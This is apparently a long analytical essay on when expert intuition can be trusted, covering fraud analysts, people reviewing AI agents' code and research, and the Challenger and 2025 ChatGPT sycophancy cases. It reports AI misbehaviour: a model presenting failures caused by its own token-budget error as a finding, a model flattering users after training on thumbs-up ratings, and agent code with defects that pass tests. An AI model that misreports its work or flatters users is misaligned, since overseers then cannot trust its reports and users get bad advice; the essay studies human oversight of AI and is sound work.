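Someone who approved every payment would score 50% in the first experiment and 85% in the second, which is better than the analysts did in the second experiment even with the model's help. But accuracy doesn't account for the cost of mistakes, and approving everything would be expensive. By Amarasinghe and colleagues' measure, the analysts' mistakes cost about 9% of the revenue the retailer could have earned from these payments. If fraudulent and honest payments are of similar size, approving everything would cost about 13% and blocking everything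 20%. The 9% somewhat understates the cost of the analysts' mistakes, because the researchers assumed that every escalated case was decided correctly.

The model's score made the analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by about 6 in the second. The analysts approved about three-quarters of the payments in a sample where half were fraudulent, possibly because they expected fraud to be fairly rare, as it was in their normal work. That expectation would explain the low hit rates in the first experiment better than the drop in accuracy when the score appeared. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the results. With only three analysts, it is hard to say whether a score generally improves decisions.

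The explanations did not make decisions significantly more accurate than the score alone in either experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried fake explanations, some of which listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. The analysts rated the fake explanations as worse than the real ones but did about as well with them. They said they were sure of 27–36% of their decisions with the real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone. This fits Kahneman and Klein's warning that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

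### Sending each alert to the right analyst

If analysts are good at different things, a company could try to send each alert to whoever is most likely to get it right. One method, called learning to defer, uses past decisions to choose whether the model or a person should handle a case, and in some versions which person. A simpler method, rejection learning, sends people the cases where the model is uncertain, without considering who will receive them.

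Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, built a dataset for testing such algorithms on applications to open a bank account. Their algorithm estimates how likely each analyst is to make each kind of mistake on a case, and combines the two into an expected cost:

expected cost = 0.054 × P(wrongly declines) + P(misses a fraud)

The weight of 0.054 means one missed fraud counts as much as about 19 wrongly declined applicants. Under that assumption, the analyst in the earlier example who became stricter would have been right to do so.

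Analysts can handle only a limited number of cases, so the algorithm has to plan ahead. Suppose two analysts have time for one alert each, with these expected costs.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Second alert | 0.12 | 0.40 |

A greedy algorithm gives the first alert to A, who is slightly better at it. B then has to take the second, for a total of 0.50. An algorithm that considers both alerts together gives the first to B and the second to A, which lowers the total to 0.27.

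Alves and colleagues tried both methods with a team of 50 simulated analysts. The model alone had a total cost of 918. Passing uncertain cases to random members of the mixed team reduced this to between 746 and 768, depending on conditions such as workload and absences. Matching cases to individuals did slightly worse, at 765 to 790. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few frauds for the algorithm to learn which analysts were likely to miss one. Planning ahead did beat random assignment when every analyst had simple habits, such as relying heavily on the model's score.

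The results show that personalised assignment can fail even when analysts differ. They can't show how much human analysts add to a model, because the researchers built that benefit into the simulation. Each simulated analyst starts from the correct answer, and a formula flips it with a probability that depends on the details of the application, so the simulated analysts have access to the truth in a way that no real analyst does. They also don't tire or become stricter after a run of missed frauds. Every application in the dataset has a known outcome, so the selective-labels problem doesn't arise.

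Alves and colleagues say that building a working system would require decisions from real analysts. They found only two suitable public datasets of real human decisions, one of 4,374 chest X-rays and one of 1,471 tweets. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) improved the method for assigning cases, but again tested it on simulated analysts. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, learning to defer also works poorly when the data change over time. The paper proposes switching between ways of assigning cases depending on how uncertain the system is.

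### Criminals who adapt to the reviewers

Fraud data change partly because criminals respond to the checks. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called smurfing. A data analyst who had worked for a money-transfer company told Bosma that some people used to exchange several hundred thousand euros a week. When the company set a limit of €20,000, he saw 20 different people come in with €20,000 each.

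Banks keep many of their other thresholds secret. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) tested whether launderers had learned a Danish bank's secret thresholds and found no sign that they had. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the bank's monitoring works.

An analyst's unwritten judgment is harder to leak than a threshold, an advantage of tacit knowledge that radiologists don't need. But criminals can still learn from which frauds get through, and Amarasinghe and colleagues note that a retailer with lax checks attracts more fraud. Criminals also have good reason to abandon any method that analysts reliably catch, so the cases analysts remember go out of date.

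Some changes in method remove the cue altogether. A thief who takes over an account may log in from an unfamiliar device, but a victim who has been tricked into paying uses their own. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, therefore assumes that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of the scams that manipulate the victim. *PixSim* had to assume these figures, and found no public source even for how long a review takes.

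### Language models that prepare the case

Since 2025, researchers have been using language models to automate parts of the investigation. *FAA Framework* (2025) aims to automate most of the work of investigating card fraud, especially finding and documenting the relevant evidence. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* combines a fraud model with an AI agent that investigates cases and sends only some cases to a person. It also aims to let an auditor reconstruct which evidence and rules led to each decision, an account few analysts could give of their own intuitions.

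*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports results from a system in everyday use that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. A model picks out suspicious accounts, and a language model writes a short summary of the red flags and the evidence for each. The number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, and the share that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to 89%, so worthwhile alerts rose from about 129 to about 269 a month.

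This is a large improvement, but the figures don't show how much of it came from the written explanations and how much from better detection. If analysts' verdicts decide which alerts count as worthwhile, a persuasive explanation could also raise the score even if the software catches no more criminals. The analysts said the explanations helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible, and drew their attention to "specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor". So analysts may be learning new cues from the software, as well as supplying it with the ones they already use.

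Automated filtering makes the work manageable, but it also narrows what analysts see. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which simple rules produce about 533,000 alerts a day, far more than any team could review. A machine-learning model cuts this to about 255, enough work for 12 to 14 analysts. The model is clearly the better option, because analysts faced with half a million alerts would choose more or less arbitrarily which ones to review. But analysts who use the model will learn nothing about the laundering it misses unless the bank also gives them some accounts chosen at random.

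### Whether the analysts' intuition deserves trust

Card-fraud analysts arguably meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. In the second experiment, they blocked 49% of the frauds and 12–19% of the honest payments, even though the software had already removed the easy cases. A chargeback is strong evidence of a mistake, and contacting a customer can settle a doubtful case in minutes. Cues can be worth learning even if they stop working when criminals change their methods.

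An analyst could work for years and still have little idea how many honest customers they block. The feedback they do get comes late, and by the time a chargeback arrives the fraudsters may have moved on. The experiments offer some reassurance about the analysts' skill, but they involved only three people, who still missed at least half of the frauds.

The case for trusting analysts' intuition is stronger for some parts of the job than others. Chargebacks can teach a card-fraud analyst which payments look more suspicious than others, but not how suspicious a payment should be before they block it. A retailer could reasonably rely on its analysts to rank doubtful payments, and check a random sample of blocked ones to set the threshold for blocking. Money-laundering analysts rarely find out the truth about the transactions they report or clear, so their years of experience are much weaker evidence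 that their intuition is right.

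## People reviewing the work of AI systems

Someone who reviews an AI system's work can often test it before deciding, whereas a fraud analyst can seldom test a payment. A programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can look up a quotation. But a test covers only what somebody thought to test, so the reviewer has to judge the rest.

Software is the clearest example. A contributor to a shared project submits a change as a "pull request", and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main code. Automated tests are about as explicit as criteria can be, since a computer applies them, but no project has a complete written account of what its maintainers will merge.

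### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough to merge

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the two standards twice. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but the researchers estimated that these would still need 26 minutes of work on average.

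Much of the gap between passing the tests and being fit to merge does not depend on tacit knowledge. None of the four came with adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing errors. Projects can write down requirements that cover all of these, and software can check some of them. Only two of the four had other quality problems, such as verbose, brittle or hard-to-read code, which a written standard is most likely to miss.

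METR's own staff made those judgments, and both projects have unusually high standards. For the follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three other projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one, and asked them to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the first study. They would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

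The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had long since merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. The finding that about half of the passing changes were not good enough already includes this correction.

The maintainers may have a stable standard even though they rejected a third of their own projects' code. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so most of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches. The conditions were also artificial, since the maintainers were reviewing old code without their usual automated checks. The models were at a disadvantage because they had one attempt at each task, while human contributors normally revise their work after feedback. METR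 doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The newest model dates from September 2025.

A maintainer judges both whether the code works and whether it belongs in the project. The first is a matter of fact, which a later bug report can settle. The second depends on what the people who run the project will accept, much as whether a joke is acceptable depends on the platform.

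### What Epoch's graders noticed

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tried handing its own work to AI models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the grading rubric's items. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models, including the newest two, met the employee standard on any task.

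Some of the faults would have been easy to miss. In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce (their token budget), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. A grader using a checklist might check whether the report states a finding and supports it with data, and this report did both. To catch the mistake, a grader had to find the result odd enough to ask where it came from.

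Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it still produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer drew a simple one. Epoch could add "avoid clutter" to its rubric, but a newcomer would need to see many of its charts to know what counts as clutter. In the November round, the models also reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about letting them grade.

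Epoch's staff graded against a rubric, so they had put part of their standard into words. They could also point to each fault once they had found it, unlike the testers who felt uneasy about a ChatGPT update in 2025. Anyone can now add "check that the token budget was large enough" to a list, just as Facebook and YouTube added exceptions after each embarrassing removal. It is harder to notice the next mistake of this kind before it is on the list.

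### Defects that pass every check

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested whether people notice a defect when nothing draws their attention to it. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least basic Python. Each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an obvious defect that failed the automatic checks, and one with a "silent" defect that passed them.

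The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They had the full list of requirements, and could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. Between the rounds, they learned how their first three solutions had done.

In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a member's charges. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. For a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund, it would give a balance of $40 instead of zero. Running the example supplied with the task, or a test with a cancelled charge, would not necessarily reveal the problem. A participant had to think to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

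Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They fixed one more defect in each round in another way. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
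| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

Participants did some extra checking on 65 of the 71 tasks, but this often meant rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. The largest drop came when they had to decide what might be wrong. On five tasks, they produced output that showed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

All the requirements were in writing, but they did not fully work as explicit criteria, because people without enough experience could not use them to reach the right verdict. Programmers who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for self-rated intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

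Experience with AI agents, however, had no detectable connection with fixing defects. With 36 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but there is good reason to expect little. People who use agents every day get plenty of practice at accepting their work, but they may never learn about the silent defects they accepted. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, such practice should not make them experts.

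The improvement in the second round is harder to interpret. Participants chose better checks and read the results better, though they checked no more often than before. Their gains in recognising and fixing defects remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. Those differences were large, with participants fixing 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in the hardest one. Participants may have learned from the feedback what to look for, but many also learned that the study contained traps, a hint developers don't get at work. One participant said knowing about the traps was why they checked more thoroughly.

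Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least relative to each person's usual rating. The sixteen people who dealt with one silent defect but missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they dealt with. A manager would therefore learn more from asking "did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" than from asking "are you sure?"

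Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. But they spent a larger share of their time on those tasks without typing, which suggests they were reading or thinking. A company that measures its reviewers' diligence by their clicks and keystrokes could easily reward the less diligent ones.

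An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second group had only six people, so this only weakly suggests that one success is enough to restore trust.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents ask for approval so often, and produce so much to read, that people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their article is a position paper and has no measurements of its own. Dissanayake's experiment supports the point about passing tests better than the point about losing attention, since it lasted only six tasks.

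### Where people are right and the AI is wrong

People are useful as overseers to the extent that they correctly judge the items the AI gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often people do so. They collected 3,957 items with known answers from eight datasets. In some datasets, the rater had to decide whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Others tested factual knowledge, reasoning or judgments of bias.

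The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgments, which works out to three per item under each of three conditions (no help and two kinds of AI help). The researchers treated each set of three answers as a committee's votes and took the most common answer as its verdict. Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model working alone.

The AI was right on 65.3% of all items, and the committees were right on another 12.7% that the AI got wrong. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either side had it would be right on 78.0%.

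In one form of help, the AI gave each rater up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each. The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the items the AI got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The table shows what this means for all the items, with the last column calculated from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report.

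| Outcome | People without help | People with three suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only the AI right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| Accuracy with perfect selection | 78.0% | 72.4% |

With the AI's help, people's answers had become more like the AI's, and the share of items on which they could correct it had fallen by nearly half. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this and conclude that the help was harmless. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another suggestion on its list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one on a dataset about lying, and 16% on one about values. The other kind of help, in which the AI split the question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers, caused a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%, on the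 items that the model providing it got wrong.

The 78% is an upper limit that nobody should expect to reach, because perfect selection requires already knowing the answer. Some of the 12.7% must also be luck. On a yes-or-no question, a person guessing at random would be right half the time when the AI was wrong, and perfect selection would count those correct guesses as contributions.

A better measure of what people add is how much a realistic selection method can gain from them. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources. Even the best selection rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, did 0.3 points worse on average than using the better of the two sources alone. The main difficulty was telling which answers were wrong. The AI's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.7, and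 agreement among the three raters did so with an AUC of 0.64. People and AI evidently make different mistakes, but Shi and colleagues found no reliable way to use that difference to improve results.

The raters were crowd workers recruited through Prolific, not experts in the subjects they judged. A maintainer or a radiologist might have more independent knowledge to lose, or might retain it better. The comparison between the conditions is also observational, so other differences between them could have contributed to the fall, and the researchers do not claim that the help caused it.

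### Why AI help worked for default judgments

In another study, AI help made reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt-collection cases in Los Angeles. A court can give a default judgment, a ruling for the side that sued, when the other side never responds. Since nobody is there to object, court staff have to check that the claim meets the legal requirements, and they have about four minutes per case.

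The researchers built an assistant that checks seven requirements, such as whether the lawsuit was filed within four years of the last payment. A language model first selects relevant quotations and tables from the case file. Software confirms that each one is in the file, and the model then recommends a verdict, citing this evidence. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. The students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement.

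| Average over the seven requirements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| Assistant alone | 93% |
| Students with the assistant | 94% |

Most of the gain came from following good advice. Students using the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. Based on the rates Worledge and colleagues report for each requirement, students found about 67 of 89 defects without the assistant and 75 with it, and their false alarms fell by nearly half.

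The most obvious difference from the crowd workers' tasks is that lawyers had already put the criteria into words. A student who is shown the line with the date of the last payment can confirm it much faster than they could have found it in a file of about 55 pages. Requirements that involved a long search showed some of the largest gains. By contrast, an argument for each of three possible answers gives the reader little to check, since a wrong answer can also come with a persuasive argument.

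The AI's own accuracy may matter even more. With the suggested answers, the crowd workers' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items the AI got right and fell by 16.1 points on items it got wrong. The overall effect depends on how many items there are of each kind:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

Now suppose people reacted in exactly the same way to an AI that was right 93% of the time, like the court assistant:

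0.93 × 7.3 − 0.07 × 16.1 ≈ +5.7 points

The same tendency to defer would have produced a gain about as large as the one the law students showed. Real people would probably not react identically, but the calculation shows that the two studies could reach different conclusions about whether AI help works even if people responded to it the same way in both. Even a court with a very accurate assistant should therefore want to know how well its reviewers do on the cases the assistant gets wrong.

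The studies also differ in their reviewers and designs. The law students were trained for this task, and random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the improvement to the assistant. They were also a demanding comparison group. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which the court's normal procedure lacks. Novices with a good checklist and enough time may well do better at this kind of work than experienced staff in a hurry.

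AI help is promising where the criteria are written down and the evidence is quick to verify. But when reviewers rely on an impression they can't fully explain, showing them the AI's verdict first puts that impression at risk. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before they see any advice. They also cite earlier work in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict.

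### When the model is replaced

People who work with one AI model for months learn its habits. They might notice that it forgets to update the documentation, or that it writes especially long comments when it has misunderstood the task. Some of this knowledge will be memories of particular cases that nobody has turned into a rule. A replacement model may make different mistakes, and under Nosofsky's formula, the old memories help little with failures that don't resemble them.

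A cue can also remain but become misleading. Suppose the old model's untidy code usually contained a bug, so a maintainer learned to read untidy code slowly and tidy code quickly. If the new model writes tidy code even when it is wrong, the maintainer will rush through changes that need attention and feel as sure as before.

The second METR study is indirect evidence that models' errors change in this way. It covered four Anthropic models and GPT-5, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus failed the automated tests less often and failed on code quality alone more often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5, released shortly before it, was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. A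 maintainer who switched between these models would have had to look for different problems each time.

More recent changes have been quick too. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) describes 26 difficult coding tasks that Snorkel AI, which sells training data and evaluations, gave to both models. The success rate rose from 53% with Fable 5.1 to 71% with Fable 5.2, and failures in the terminal partway through a task nearly vanished. Anyone who had become good at spotting those failures had little further use for the skill. Epoch similarly dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try.

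But some weaknesses are common to many models. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms that people and AI models had made of 82 scientific papers. GPT-5.2 did better overall than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The three AI models, each from a different company, shared 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not have. These included a limited grasp of the methods customary in a particular subfield, losing track of material in long papers, and overstating minor problems. Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of people.

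Shi and colleagues likewise found that the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, Google's model, were more closely correlated with each other (0.60) than either model's errors were with people's (0.41). Some of what a reviewer learns from catching one model's mistakes therefore applies to its competitors. Neither study compares successive generations, so less may carry over when a company replaces its model with a much better one.

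All this evidence concerns the models' errors, not whether reviewers get worse at finding them. To test that, researchers could train people on one model's work, with feedback, and then have them judge unseen work by both that model and its successor. If they did well on the first and badly on the second, after allowing for how hard the errors are to find, then what they had learned about the first model would no longer apply. Dissanayake found that Python skill helped and experience with agents did not, as we would expect if knowledge of the work stays useful longer than knowledge of the tool. The poor feedback that users of agents get could equally explain this result.

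Better models also give reviewers fewer mistakes to learn from. A maintainer who reviews 20 changes a week sees ten bad ones if half are bad, but only one if 5% are. At the 5% rate, if the company replaces the model after three months, the maintainer will have seen about 13 of its failures, minus any they did not notice. They could learn faster if someone planted known defects in the new model's work and told them afterwards which ones they had missed. The defects would have to resemble the new model's own mistakes, so someone would first need to identify those mistakes by closely examining a sample of its work.

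## Unquantified warnings before the Challenger launch and a ChatGPT update

A reviewer who senses a fault still has to persuade somebody to act on it. Engineers failed to do this the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT although some of its testers had misgivings. In both cases, the people who were worried had no numbers to support their concerns.

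### What the engineers knew about the cold

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring as backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the project.

On 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers in Utah recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later took testimony from the participants.

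Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold rubber is harder, so sealing a joint with it would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed too late, the secondary one might not seal at all. He had also inspected the boosters from the 53°F flight and found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the primary ring. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that he knew the conditions were "away from goodness". When someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that much more had leaked on the colder flight.

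His knowledge was therefore only partly tacit. He could describe how the joint might fail, but he couldn't say how cold was too cold. Handling the damaged parts had also taught him something that his photographs did not convey to the managers.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the sketches and photographs again until they realised nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

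### A rule made for launching

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years in the archives for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), she explains that NASA's engineers could use hunches and intuition in the laboratory, but a launch recommendation had to rest on quantitative analysis. This rule is sensible when it keeps people who want to launch from relying on confidence alone, but the night before the Challenger launch, NASA applied it to people who wanted to stop. Vaughan thinks the engineers' concerns and hunches should have been enough to stop the launch, though she adds that this is clear only in retrospect.

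Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove instead that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints did not fail, so anybody who had "proved" that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

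The same thing happened in 2003, before the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. When engineers asked for pictures of the damage, managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need." According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers wanted proof that the strike was dangerous, but the engineers needed the pictures to supply it.

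Vaughan's research also makes the Challenger decision look less foolish than it does in most accounts. Thiokol's charts set a limit of 53°F but included data suggesting that the O-rings would hold at 30°F. Some charts came from presentations in which the same engineers had recommended launching. They had treated O-ring damage as a tolerable risk for years because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan (2004) points out in *Theorizing disaster* that fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission heard only the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching that night, but some evidently supported it. He also disliked Vaughan's emphasis on culture and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

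A better analysis might have persuaded the managers. The discussion had focused on two damaged flights, the coldest and the warmest, which made temperature look irrelevant. Finding out whether cold mattered also required looking at the flights without damage. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that presenting the O-ring results from every flight would probably have changed the decision, but notes that it is unclear how much of this data anyone had collected in one place. Because the engineers wanted a decision before NASA began fuelling the shuttle after midnight, they divided the charts among themselves and never checked them together. Another day could have given them time to quantify at least part of their worry.

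### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company had checked the update.

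Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran safety tests and offline evaluations, its term for automated tests on fixed sets of questions. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which is informally called a "vibe check". The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the update. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

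The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said had probably made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests use the same ratings, among other measures, so a model that has learned to please users will naturally do well on them. The expert testers judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI's published guidelines say it should. Those guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. Someone could have collected that data, as someone could have collected the missing data on the O-rings.

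By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake seemed to be trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agreed, saying that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measures. But this gives the testers a little too much credit, because they had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Any update that alters a model's personality is likely to feel slightly off to someone who knew the old version well.

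OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and publish known limitations with each update. In its statement, OpenAI didn't specify who can block a release or how strong a misgiving has to be to block one.

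### How often a warning is right

Both cases are well known because the people who worried turned out to be right. Companies have little reason to publicize releases that went well despite testers' doubts, so famous failures can't show how often such warnings are wrong.

There are signs that many unquantified warnings are false alarms. The AI newsletter Interconnects notes that odd-seeming models are common during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. At NASA, according to Vaughan, everyone had a tight, nauseous feeling in the stomach towards the end of a countdown. On the morning of the Challenger launch, the Thiokol engineer Bob Ebeling predicted a catastrophe, as his daughter recalled in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. If people feel dread before every launch, it doesn't help them pick out the one that will fail. The engineers' formal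 objection was better evidence, because they had never before recommended against a launch on the night before it.

The value of a warning depends on how common faults are and how often the testers are wrong. Suppose that a company makes 1,000 releases, of which 5% are faulty. Its testers sense 60% of the faulty ones and raise a false alarm on 10% of the rest. They will give 30 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so a warning is right 24% of the time. Of the 875 releases that prompt no warning, 20 are faulty, or 2.3%. Although most warnings are false, a release that prompts one is about ten times as likely to be faulty as one that doesn't.

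### When a short delay is worth it

Suppose that a short delay does 1 unit of harm, a faulty release does 20, and investigators find half of all faults during the delay. Delaying after a warning then prevents 0.24 × 0.5 × 20 = 2.4 units of harm on average, more than twice the harm it does. At these rates, a delay is worthwhile whenever a faulty release does more than about eight times as much harm as the delay.

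The table compares four policies over the 1,000 releases, assuming that cancelling a sound release costs 10.

| Policy | Delays | Faulty releases that go out | Sound releases cancelled | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore warnings | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Delay after a warning | 125 | 35 | 0 | 825 |
| Delay every release | 1,000 | 25 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Cancel after a warning | 0 | 20 | 95 | 1,350 |

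Cancelling lets the fewest faulty releases through, but it is worse overall than ignoring the testers, because most of their warnings are false. After a cancellation, as after a fraud analyst blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the warning was right, whereas a delay gives people a chance to find out.

The advantage of delaying depends on the false-alarm rate. If the testers raised false alarms on 30% of sound releases, fewer than 10% of their warnings would be right. The company would delay 315 releases, and the total cost would be 1,015, slightly worse than ignoring the warnings. A company that wants to use its testers' instincts should therefore record each warning before the release and check the outcome later. Measuring a tester's hit rate would take a long time because faults are rare, but a tester who objects to nearly everything would soon stand out.

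On these figures, a short delay for Challenger looks like an easy choice. But Thiokol's engineers had proposed a limit of 53°F, which would have applied to every later flight too. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. A permanent limit would have been much more disruptive than holding one launch, so it was reasonable to want stronger evidence for it. The engineers might have done better to ask for a day or two. A few hours might not have been enough. Vaughan notes that every launch had a morning and an afternoon window, and that forecasters expected 40–50°F that afternoon, which would still have been colder than any previous launch.

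OpenAI had less to lose from a faulty release than NASA had from a faulty launch, because it could restore the old version within days, although some users may have acted on bad advice in the meantime. A delay would also have done little harm, but it would have helped only if someone had asked the testers what was bothering them and then designed a test for it. Running the same A/B test for longer would probably have produced the same reassuring result.

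### The power to stop before giving a reason

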